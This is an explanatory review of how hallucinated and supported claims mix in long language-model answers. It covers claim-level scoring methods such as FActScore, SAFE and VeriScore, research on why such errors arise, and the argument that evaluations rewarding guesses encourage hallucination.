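# True and hallucinated claims in the same long answer, and methods to reduce unsupported content

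## What counts as a supported claim, and how long answers are scored

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs trained on a very large amount of text to reply to requests in ordinary language. When a person asks for more than a quick fact, the reply often contains dozens of separate factual statements over several paragraphs. Some of these can be true and others invented, all worded with the same confidence. Researchers call the invented statements hallucinations, and since 2023 they have developed fairly standard ways of counting them.

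The following biography, composed as an illustration, has this mixture:

> Mary I was Queen of England and Ireland from 1553 until her death in 1558. She was the daughter of Henry VIII and Catherine of Aragon. She was born at Windsor Castle in 1516 and married Philip of Spain at Winchester Cathedral in 1554. On the day of her coronation she gave her gardener a silver ring.

Most of it is right. Mary's birthplace was Greenwich, though, not Windsor, and the gardener's ring is pure invention.

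A language model produces such a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It processes the request and everything written so far, then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "Born at", the tokens for Greenwich, Windsor and Hampton might all have some probability, and the sentence would continue equally smoothly after any of them. The model doesn't look anything up unless the developer has connected it to a search engine or a set of documents.

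Long-form question answering is the task of answering a question with a paragraph or more. *ElementCheck* (2026), a paper on automatic fact-checking, describes a collection of 400 such answers that average 465 words and 31 sentences. Long answers usually mix right and wrong information, often within a single sentence. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that 40% of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT mixed information that Wikipedia supported with information that it did not. Long answers are therefore scored by claim rather than by sentence. A claim is one statement that a reader can check as true or false by itself.

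### False claims and unsupported claims

Checking a claim means comparing it with a source, and the result depends on the source. Suppose a checker has only one document, a page about the Tudor succession that lists each monarch's titles, parents, years of birth and death, and years of reign. The checker would judge four of the claims about Mary as follows.

| Claim | True? | Does the succession page bear it out? | Does anything findable bear it out? |
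|---|---|---|---|
| Henry VIII was Mary's father | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mary's wedding took place at Winchester Cathedral | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mary's birthplace was Windsor Castle | No | No | No, and other sources contradict it |
| Mary gave her gardener a ring on her coronation day | Invented | No | No, and nothing contradicts it either |

The Winchester claim is true and easy to confirm, but a checker with only the succession page must mark it as unsupported. A good encyclopedia will refute the Windsor claim, which is false. A search will neither confirm nor refute the claim that the queen gave her gardener a ring, because nobody records that such a gift was not made.

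A claim is supported if the chosen reference confirms it, and unsupported otherwise. An unsupported claim may still be true. A hallucinated claim is an unsupported claim that the model states as fact.

This also happens with real answers. Min and colleagues checked 30 claims that their annotators had marked as unsupported in biographies by Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web. One claim was that Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of *Românul*. Wikipedia's page about *Românul* confirms this, but the annotator had looked at the page about Arbore, which does not. A false claim can also have support. According to one sentence on Wikipedia, the film *Kick* won Sajid Nadiadwala "various" awards for a first-time director, but a table on the same site lists one. A model that repeated the sentence would be wrong even though Wikipedia supports it. For reasons like these, Min and colleagues measure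 whether a claim is supported by a source that the reader considers reliable, rather than whether it is true.

The evidence in *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) suggests that a failed check rarely means the claim is false. Three people compared 320 claims from model answers with Google results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted under 3%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%. The researchers then investigated 15 of the inconclusive claims further. Two were too vague to check, and the full text of a web page confirmed one. Of the other 12, more searching found weak evidence against one and no relevant evidence for or against the remaining 11. Some of those 11 may have been true, and a specialist with a library might have been able to tell. A high rate of unsupported claims is therefore not the same as a high rate of errors, although much of the literature conflates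 the two.

Song and colleagues merged outright contradictions with inconclusive cases into one "unsupported" label because contradictions were so rare. Such two-way verdicts are common. *FactBench* (2024) keeps a separate "undecidable" label for claims that are ambiguous, partly correct or lack context, but its hallucination score penalises both these and unsupported claims.

Researchers also disagree about what the word hallucination means. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) reserve it for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text the user supplied. In their example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Paris games have ended. The answer is wrong, but it agrees with what the model learned, so they call it a failure of factuality, not a hallucination. They separate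 the two because a model can hallucinate less by declining to answer when unsure, whereas correcting out-of-date knowledge requires new information.

Training data makes a poor reference because outsiders mostly cannot search it, as *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) points out. To get around this problem, Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data. Their test of long answers counts a claim as hallucinated if Wikipedia passages refute it or are not enough to verify it. In practice, both definitions lead to counting the claims that some reference does not support.

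### The five steps of scoring

The usual procedure has five steps. A checker, which is an automatic system built around one or more language models, can carry out all of them.

The checker first splits the answer into claims. The four-sentence biography of Mary yields twelve: she was Queen of England; she was Queen of Ireland; her reign began in 1553; she died in 1558; Henry was her father; Catherine was her mother; she was born at Windsor Castle; she was born in 1516; she married Philip; the wedding was at Winchester Cathedral; the wedding was in 1554; and she gave her gardener the ring. If the checker judged whole sentences instead, it would have to reject the entire third sentence because the Windsor claim is wrong, even though the other four claims in that sentence are right.

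Next, each claim has to make sense on its own. "Her birthplace was Windsor Castle" is useless as a search query, so the checker replaces "Her" with "Mary I of England's". Then it looks for evidence in a given document, in Wikipedia or on the web. A language model judges whether the evidence supports the claim.

The last step is to calculate factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are supported. The succession page supports seven of the twelve claims about Mary, so the precision is 58%. With the whole web as the reference, ten are supported and the precision is 83%. Because the same answer can score so differently, a precision figure means little unless the reference is reported with it.

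### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

FActScore, the 2023 method of Min and colleagues, set the pattern. For an answer *y* that contains the set of claims *A*, and a knowledge source *C*, the precision is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathbb{I}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it does not. A model's FActScore is the average of *f* over the questions that the model answers. Refusals drop out of the average, so a model can raise its score by declining the hard questions.

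The formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. The second assumption is the least realistic. If the biography had named the wrong father for Mary, that error would have lowered the score as much as the claim about the gardener's ring did. Min and colleagues chose biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because the other two assumptions hold fairly well for them.

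The researchers requested biographies of 183 people from three systems of the time. For each answer, paid annotators corrected a machine-made list of claims, between 26 and 41 claims on average, and labelled every claim. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity 71.5%. The labelling cost about $4 per answer, so the researchers also built an automatic version, which retrieves Wikipedia passages for each claim and has a language model label it true or false. They used it to score 6,500 more biographies, which would have cost $26,000 by hand.

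Biographies are easy material for this method because they consist mostly of names, dates and places. In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues extended it to other subjects with LongFact, a set of questions written by GPT-4 on 38 topics. Bang and colleagues give the example "What can you tell me about the Ghost Orchid?" LongFact came with its own checker, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). Unlike FActScore, SAFE rewrites vague references so that each claim stands alone, discards claims irrelevant to the question, and searches Google instead of Wikipedia. According to Fan and colleagues, a language model writes a query for the claim, receives short snippets from Google, and uses what it has found to write the next query. After five rounds it reasons over the snippets and gives a verdict. Searching the web lets a checker handle a wider range of questions, but search results change from month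 to month, which makes scores from different dates hard to compare.

SAFE and FActScore both treat everything in an answer as checkable. Song and colleagues showed that this works badly outside biographies. SAFE extracted "claims" such as "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better" from ordinary text. It also split one statement about a museum into four overlapping claims, the first being that Longwood House is a place. Trivial claims raise precision, and opinions or figures of speech that no source could confirm lower it.

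VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with any time and place details needed to identify it. It does not check advice, opinion, fiction or hypotheticals. The extractor reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can resolve pronouns without a separate rewriting step. Three annotators compared the extracted claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgments. After extraction, VeriScore searches Google using each claim as the query, and a model judges the claim against up to ten results.

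Part of the change was to allow longer claims, because some statements lose their meaning when a checker splits them. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's 1968 karate title "solidified" his reputation. The title and the reputation are each easy to confirm, but checking them separately doesn't test the link that the sentence asserts between them. Such claims are common in explanations and rare in biographies, and they tend to be judged inconclusive.

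*Only Say What You Know* (2026), a paper on training models to leave out uncertain claims, still uses VeriScore as its main measure and runs it with GPT-5.

### Why precision is not enough

A model can get a perfect precision score by writing only "Mary I was Queen of England." Such an answer lacks coverage, which is the share of the information expected in a good answer that is actually included. (Papers usually call this recall.) Min and colleagues give the example of a paragraph on Mary I written by a real model. Its precision is high, but it ends with Mary declared illegitimate and excluded from the succession, and leaves out how she later came to the throne.

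Measuring coverage properly requires a list of everything a good answer should include. *VeriFact* (2025) presents a test that compiles these lists from human-written answers and from the answers of strong models. The test excludes questions with too many acceptable answers to list, such as one about the top ten restaurants in Tokyo. On the remaining questions, models with high precision did not always have high coverage.

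LongFact avoids the need for a list. It takes the number of supported claims as a rough stand-in for coverage and compares it with a target number, *K*. If an answer makes *n* claims, of which *S* are supported, then

$$P = \frac{S}{n}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

and the score is 0 if *S* is 0. *P* is the factual precision. *R<sub>K</sub>* rises with each supported claim until there are *K* of them, and then stays at 1. F<sub>1</sub>@K is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays low when either part is low. As long as *S* is no greater than *K*, the expression simplifies to 2*S*/(*n* + *K*).

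One answer might have 3 claims, all supported, while another has 40 claims, 34 of them supported. Wei and colleagues reported results at *K* = 64 and *K* = 178, and Song and colleagues used *K* = 32 for LongFact questions.

| Measure | 3 claims, all supported | 40 claims, 34 supported |
|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 3/3 = 100% | 34/40 = 85% |
| Recall at *K* = 64 | 3/64 = 4.7% | 34/64 = 53.1% |
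| F<sub>1</sub>@64 | 6/67 = 9.0% | 68/104 = 65.4% |
| F<sub>1</sub>@178 | 6/181 = 3.3% | 68/218 = 31.2% |
| F<sub>1</sub>@32 | 6/35 = 17.1% | 91.9% |
| F<sub>1</sub>@3 | 100% | 91.9% |

The three-claim answer has higher precision, although the other gives the reader eleven times as many supported claims. F<sub>1</sub>@*K* reverses the order by a wide margin at any of the three published values of *K*. The two measures also rank real models differently. In the original LongFact results, as reported by Bang and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of all the models, 92.8%, but an F<sub>1</sub>@64 of only 73.5%, against 95.0% for GPT-4 Turbo. Precision's bias towards short answers also matters when it is used as a training target, because getting one fact right is much easier than getting fifty right, and both earn 100%. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and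 colleagues, 2025) found that a model trained on a factuality score alone drifted towards shorter and less detailed answers.

The combined score depends heavily on *K*, as the last row of the table shows, and there is no correct value for *K*. For each kind of question, Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested. The median was 26 for biographies, which would give the biography of Mary a score of 20/38, or 53%. It was 4 for a set of questions with short answers. On that set, GPT-4o had slightly higher precision than Claude 3 Haiku, but Haiku got the better score because it made 5.5 claims per answer, compared with 3.4 for GPT-4o. The researchers concede that it is debatable whether longer answers deserve that preference.

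The formula also rewards guessing. While an answer has fewer than *K* supported claims, adding a claim raises its expected score if the chance that the claim is supported exceeds *S*/(*n* + *K*), which is half the current score. For the 40-claim answer at *K* = 64, that threshold is 34/104, or about 33%, so even a claim twice as likely to be unsupported as supported would raise the expected score slightly. To raise expected precision, the claim would need a better than 85% chance of being supported. Tuning for F<sub>1</sub>@K therefore encourages a model to include uncertain claims, while tuning for precision encourages it to omit some that are probably supported.

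*R<sub>K</sub>* also counts claims that don't answer the question. Chen and colleagues found a model that, when asked who Leon Wildes was, replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision and many supported claims, but it contained almost nothing about Wildes. SAFE's relevance step is meant to remove such padding, though Song and colleagues found that it also discarded some checkable claims.

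### How LongFact stopped being hard

In the 2024 results, about 7% of the claims from even the most precise model on LongFact were unsupported. The GPT-5 models of August 2025 had a rate of around 1% without web browsing, according to Fan and colleagues, citing OpenAI's own report. This is a large drop, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate evaluations.

Even if only 1% of claims are wrong, an answer with 40 claims has about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one error, assuming errors are independent. At that error rate, LongFact could no longer compare models reliably, because automatic checkers disagree with human annotators on far more than 1% of claims. A measured difference between two models may be due entirely to checker error.

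Fan and colleagues attribute the low rate largely to the choice of questions. LongFact covers well-curated topics with extensive coverage on the web, and facts about them appear many times in a model's training data. The paper also cites earlier work that found more hallucination about people and things without a Wikipedia page. The checker, SAFE, uses only search snippets, so it can reject a true claim whose evidence is deep in a document, or accept a false one because a snippet uses similar words. These errors do little harm with encyclopedic facts, but much more with technical claims that depend on a definition or a number in a table.

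Later tests therefore use material with little web coverage and checkers that read whole documents. HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, has 950 conversations about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, each with an opening question and two follow-ups. Except in programming, the model must cite a source for its factual claims, and the checker opens that source, even if it is a PDF, to see whether it contains what the model attributes to it. The best system they tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still hallucinated about 30% of the time.

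## Why true and invented claims appear in the same answer

Even a small error rate per claim makes at least one error likely in a long answer. If each of 30 claims is right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that all 30 are right is $0.95^{30}$, or about 21%. Most of the other answers would contain one or two errors among many true claims. Each claim would have to be right 97.7% of the time to give the answer an even chance of having no errors.

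Real claims are not equally likely to be right, and their errors are not independent. How the errors are spread depends on what causes them. Suppose that 27 of the 30 claims are common knowledge, each right with probability 0.99, and that three are obscure details, each right with probability 0.59. The average is still 0.95, but 82% of the errors fall on the three details. Errors could also be concentrated in a few answers. If one answer in twenty were wrong in every claim and the rest had no errors, the average would again be 0.95, but no answer would mix true and false claims.

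In *Know When To Stop* (Spataru, Hambro and colleagues, 2024), Llama 2 70B, a model Meta released in 2023, wrote biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported some claims but not others in 458 of the biographies, every claim in 21, and none in 20. Overall, 45% of the claims were supported. If claims were independent, almost no biographies would be entirely right or entirely wrong. At that rate, even ten independent claims would all be supported only about three times in 10,000. The model evidently did much better on some people than on others, but it produced a mixture for nearly everyone.

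### Uneven knowledge

A model can learn one fact about a person without learning another. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) gives the example "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897". A model may be confident about the profession, nationality and year but unsure of the day. Most texts about Earhart mention flying, and far fewer give her date of birth.

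In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) turned this intuition into a mathematical argument about arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as a stranger's birthday or what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. They assume ideal training data, in which every document is true, contains at most one such fact, and is sampled independently from a world that does not change. They also assume that plausible false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and that nothing in the training data makes one unseen statement more likely than another.

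The argument starts with facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If one document is removed at random, its fact is missing from the remaining documents only if it appeared once. The share of documents whose fact appears only once is therefore a good estimate, called the Good–Turing estimate, of the chance that a new document will contain a fact missing from the training data. If 1,000 documents each state a birthday, and 200 of those birthdays appear nowhere else, about 20% of the birthdays stated in new documents will be missing from the training data.

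A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast gave a 30% chance. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability occur about that often, on average, in natural text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and predicting well pushes it towards calibration. A calibrated model must give about 20% of its probability to birthdays that are not in its training data, because they appear that often in real text. But the training data doesn't show which of these birthdays are correct. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

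With high probability over the choice of training data, this gives

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\geq\; \frac{\text{number of facts seen exactly once}}{n} \;-\; \text{miscalibration} \;-\; \text{small terms}$$

where *n* is the number of training documents and miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of a calibrated model. The small terms shrink as the training set grows and as false statements outnumber true ones by more.

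The bound also holds separately for each type of fact, so it is relevant to answers that mix true and invented claims. A biography combines facts that most sources repeat with facts that only one source mentions. The model can be nearly perfect on the first group and have a high minimum error rate on the second, and it writes both in the same style because its training documents present both that way.

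The argument covers less than the paper's title suggests. There is no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, since it can learn the rules. The argument also doesn't explain invented book and article titles, because publications tend to appear in many places. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be one reason for those errors. They also say that hallucination is not inevitable. Their result describes a model straight after pretraining, and developers can reduce hallucination with further training, although this makes the model less well calibrated.

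The original proof also left out prompts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends it to models that receive a question and can reply "I don't know". The paper compares writing with the simpler task of classifying a given statement as valid or invalid. A language model can do this task by accepting any statement to which it assigns a probability above a threshold. The model's error rate when writing is, roughly, at least twice its error rate as a classifier. Where the data contains no pattern, as with birthdays, the classifier has no basis for separating valid statements from invalid ones, so the model must often be wrong when it writes.

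The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that such guesses survive later training because most tests give no credit for "I don't know".

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the argument about facts seen only once. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They controlled the share of facts that appeared only once by changing how often records were repeated. As this share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The rate can stay below the share of once-only facts because the argument's lower bound on the rate subtracts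 miscalibration, which also rose.

They then fine-tuned four small pretrained language models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) using invented biographies. Again, the models hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data. The researchers also deliberately made one model, T5-Small, overconfident by repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training. Its hallucination rate fell by about 40%, as the miscalibration term would allow. In two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucination and early repetition reduced it. These experiments support the direction of the effect the theory predicts, but the models were far smaller than any current chatbot, and Miao and Kearns found that the strength of the relationship varied too much between models to give a general formula.

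### Requests for detail and recognised names

When a model does not know a fact, it makes a false claim only if it guesses. The form of a long answer encourages guessing. A biography, for example, normally includes a date of birth, an education and a career. When researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave one of their models the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without framing them as a user's question, it continued with "Pickleball". The name was unfamiliar to the model, but a sport was the most plausible way to continue the sentence.

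When asked about Batkin in a chat, the same model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, responded that it could not find a record of such a person. Developers train chat models to decline in this way. Two studies of models' internal activations suggest that whether a model answers or declines depends heavily on whether it recognises the name.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied two Gemma 2 models from Google and later repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate components, to look for components that distinguished the two groups. One was active on real names such as "12 Angry Men"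 and another on slightly wrong ones such as "20 Angry Men". The same two components distinguished known from unknown items in all four categories.

To test whether these components affect behaviour, the researchers changed them while the model was running. They asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown items. Strengthening the "unknown" component made the model decline almost every time, and it also declined to answer about a famous basketball player. Removing that component's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" component reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. Effects in the larger Gemma model and in Llama were similar but weaker.

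Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of internal features that promote "can't answer" replies appears to be active by default whenever the model responds to a user. Features for familiar people and topics suppress this group, which allows the model to answer "basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan's sport. The model declines to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, because the default features stay active. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar people in the Batkin case, the model named an apparently random sport.

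The Anthropic team then examined a hallucination they had not induced. They asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined. Some of the "known" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the team suppressed them strongly, the model eventually declined to name a paper by him too. Recognising Karpathy's name probably switched off the default refusal, although the model could not recall a paper he wrote.

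This would help explain mixed answers if it also happens in longer text, which neither study tested. The model can recognize a name while knowing only some of the facts about it. In the study by Ferrando and colleagues, an item counted as "known" if the model got two facts about it right, whatever else it got wrong. Once the model recognizes a name, little in this mechanism would stop it from supplying a birthplace or a school that it never learned. The Transformer Circuits Thread study also reports that its interventions had to be very strong, and that activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, so the mechanism it found is only part of the explanation.

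Some newer models still claim to recognise people who do not exist. *When the Text Is Silent* (November 2026) tested three models on public figures and on invented names. When the models recognised a public figure, they recalled the person's gender and age with over 97% accuracy. But Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna also claimed to recognise a specific person for 14–20% of the invented names. In those cases, anything the model went on to say about the person's life would be a guess.

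### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning can teach a model to decline when it lacks the knowledge to answer, but it can also teach it to answer anyway. Suppose a training example asks where a minor politician went to school, and the model answer names the school. If the model learned this fact in pretraining, the example trains it to recall it, but if not, the example trains it to state a specific detail it could not have recalled. Over many such examples, the model may learn to answer confidently whether or not it has the knowledge.

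Two groups tested this idea in 2024. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned models on new information and saw hallucination rates fall at first and then rise, according to a summary by Kalai and colleagues. Miao and Kearns report that Kang and colleagues also concluded that unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning increase hallucination. The initial fall in the first study means that a small amount of such training is not necessarily harmful.

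A model can get better at answering direct questions about a set of facts and still invent many details when it writes a whole biography. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned models on invented biographies, so the models had to learn every one from scratch. They measured recall by giving the start of a sentence, such as a name followed by "birthday is", and checking the model's most likely continuation. They measured hallucination by letting the model write freely. During ordinary training, recall slowly improved while the hallucination rate in free writing stayed high. Because the experiment had no comparison group of familiar facts, it does not show that unfamiliarity caused the hallucinations.

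### Early errors that lead to later ones

A model generates each word based on the words before it, including its own, so a mistake near the beginning of an answer can affect what follows. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this in ChatGPT and GPT-4 with three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set asked whether a number was prime, and the answer was always yes. The second asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the answer was always no. The third listed flights and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, and the answer was also always no.

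The researchers chose these questions because a model cannot reliably work out the answer in the single step before its first word. Both models nevertheless began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT was right on 40% of the questions and GPT-4 on only 17%. After every wrong answer, the model gave a justification. For example, GPT-4 said that 10,733 was not prime because it equals 3 × 3,577. (That product is 10,731.)

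Zhang and colleagues then extracted the false claim from each justification and asked the same model about it in a new conversation. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims and ChatGPT 67%. For example, when asked separately whether 10,733 is divisible by 3, GPT-4 correctly answered no. Lack of knowledge therefore cannot explain these errors. In its original answer, the model had already written "No", and a false factorisation was the natural way to continue.

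Asking the models to think step by step before answering greatly improved their accuracy. They made no errors on the senator questions, and their error rates were at most 10% on the primes and at most 30% on the flights. When they still went wrong, an early mistake in the reasoning often led to further false claims. These models date from 2023, and many current models reason before they reply, so they don't have to commit to an answer in their first word.

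Zhang and colleagues suspected that the effect matters in ordinary long answers but did not test this. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested it in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* by altering the first sentence of biographies written by GPT-4o. In one example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. They then had the model write the rest of each biography and compared the factual precision of the results with that of biographies continued from the original sentence.

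| First sentence used | Precision of first sentence | Precision of second sentence | Precision of all sentences after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Altered | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The added errors made almost no difference to the rest of the biography. In unaltered biographies, unsupported claims had only a weak tendency to come in runs. The correlation between one claim and the next was about 0.1, and between claims further apart it was close to zero.

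These findings are compatible with the snowballing experiment because the claims depend on each other in different ways. Defending the claim that a prime number is not prime requires inventing a factor, whereas a wrong birthday requires nothing false about Ford's films. Snowballing should therefore be strongest in arguments, calculations and explanations, and weakest in lists of separate facts. Zhao and colleagues tested only biographies, and an error about who the person is might cause more errors than a wrong date. Fan and colleagues found in HalluHard that errors can also carry over between answers in a conversation.

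### Length and position

Longer biographies are less accurate, even if early errors do little harm in them. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths. Precision was about 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, precision fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

These drops in precision are modest, but the number of unsupported claims grows quickly. If the number of claims rises in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography has five times as many claims as a 100-word one and about 8.6 times as many unsupported claims. The larger number of claims contributes more to this growth than the drop in precision does.

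Zhao and colleagues tested two explanations besides the spread of early errors. One was that a model becomes less accurate when it has a lot of preceding text to process. They had GPT-4o write about a person's early life or personal life at various lengths, then write a 200-word section on the person's career. They measured the precision of only the career section, which stayed at about 92.5% however much text came before it.

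The other explanation, which Zhao and colleagues call facts exhaustion, was that the model runs out of facts it has learned well. They tested this by comparing 400 words on one topic, such as a person's early life, with 400 words split equally between two topics. They combined the results so that both conditions covered the same topics in equal amounts. The split biographies were more precise in every pairing, by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points. For early life and personal life, precision was 85.4% with two topics and 82.5% with one. They conclude that facts exhaustion is the main cause of the decline.

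This is the best available evidence on why length matters, but it comes from a single model released in 2024. The checker may also exaggerate the effect by counting some true but obscure claims in longer biographies as errors because it could not confirm them. It compares each claim with a Wikipedia page and then, if necessary, with the results of one Google search. It agreed with human judges on 89% of claims.

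Researchers disagree more about whether errors become more frequent towards the end of an answer. Min and colleagues saw this pattern in the biographies in their 2023 study, and Spataru and colleagues measured it. For each biography, they found the point that best separated supported from unsupported claims. They then averaged the share of claims before that point that were supported and the share after it that were unsupported. A score of 1 means that every supported claim came before every unsupported one.

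Llama 2 70B averaged 0.78, and GPT-4 scored about the same although it was more accurate overall. Choosing the best dividing point pushes the score above 0.5 even when the claims are in random order, so the team compared the results with shuffled versions of the same claims. In more than 40% of the biographies, the separation was too strong to be due to chance. The dividing point was in the first tenth of the claims in 37% of cases, and fewer than 7% of the biographies had ten correct claims before the first error.

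*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports that hallucinations also concentrate at the end of long summaries of documents. In contrast, *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no consistent rise in hallucinated claims towards the end of model answers. Its breakdown by position covers answers with up to about a dozen claims, so it provides little evidence about very long ones.

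Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tasks. A summary has to stay faithful to a document the model is given, which is a different problem from recalling facts. In biographies, the position effect seems to come from the order in which people usually present information. The opening says who the person is and why they are known, and most sources agree on that. Zhao and colleagues found that precision dropped by five points between the first sentence and the second, but the remaining sentences were only slightly less precise than the second. Answers will show a position effect if they put their best-known facts first, but may not if they spread them out.

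### Rare details and errors elsewhere

Most of these causes lead to errors in rare details. Facts that few documents mention are the hardest to learn, and they tend to appear in a long answer after the common ones. A familiar name, or fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts, then makes the model more likely to guess than to decline. In the biography of Mary I, we would expect mistakes about where she was born or married, and very few about who her father was.

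Snowballing can produce errors in any claim that has to agree with an earlier mistake, even a claim as simple as whether 3 divides a number. Claims about well-known subjects can also contain popular misconceptions, because the training data repeats them.

The two kinds of error look different when a model answers the same question several times. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorted wrong answers from three models by whether they stayed the same across attempts and by how much probability the model gave to its words. As predicted, wrong answers about popular subjects tended to be stable and confident, while those about obscure subjects tended to vary and have low probability. But on questions that nobody could answer, the models often gave the same confident invention each time.

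Chauhan tested only short answers, but suggests that one biography could contain both a misconception that the model always repeats and obscure dates that change from one attempt to the next. The biographies that Zhao and colleagues collected include an example of a changing date. GPT-4o wrote in a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru that he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in February 2010, but gave the year as 2009 in its 200-word version.

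## The view that a model should leave out or soften what it is unsure of

GPT-4o dated an Indian judge's promotion to 2010 in one biography and to 2009 in another, so it was probably guessing. It could have written "around 2010" or left the date out, and the biography would have lost very little. Supporters of abstention think models should do this routinely. Abstention means declining to answer, or leaving out a claim, because the model is not sure enough. Supporters argue that models state details they are unsure of because developers train and test them in ways that reward guessing, so developers should change what they reward and give models a way to abstain.

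### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues made this case in 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They compare a language model to a student taking an exam. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and declining earns none. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, with one chance in 365 of being right, scores higher on average than "I don't know".

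Developers use these tests to compare models and choose between training methods, so the incentive affects how models are trained. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, has a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" could score lower than a reply containing hallucinations.

Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how accuracy alone can mislead. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini, a later model, answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. A leaderboard that lists only accuracy would rank o4-mini higher, even though o4-mini made more than three times as many errors. When both models were told that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini's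 accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first test was therefore due to declining more often, not to having less knowledge.

The classic remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a number between 0 and 1. Answering is better than declining if

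$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *t* reduces this to *p* − *t* > 0, so answering has a positive expected score only when the model's chance of being right exceeds *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) If the model has a 90% chance of being right, its expected score from answering is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points. At 75% the expected score is 0, and at 60% it is −0.6.

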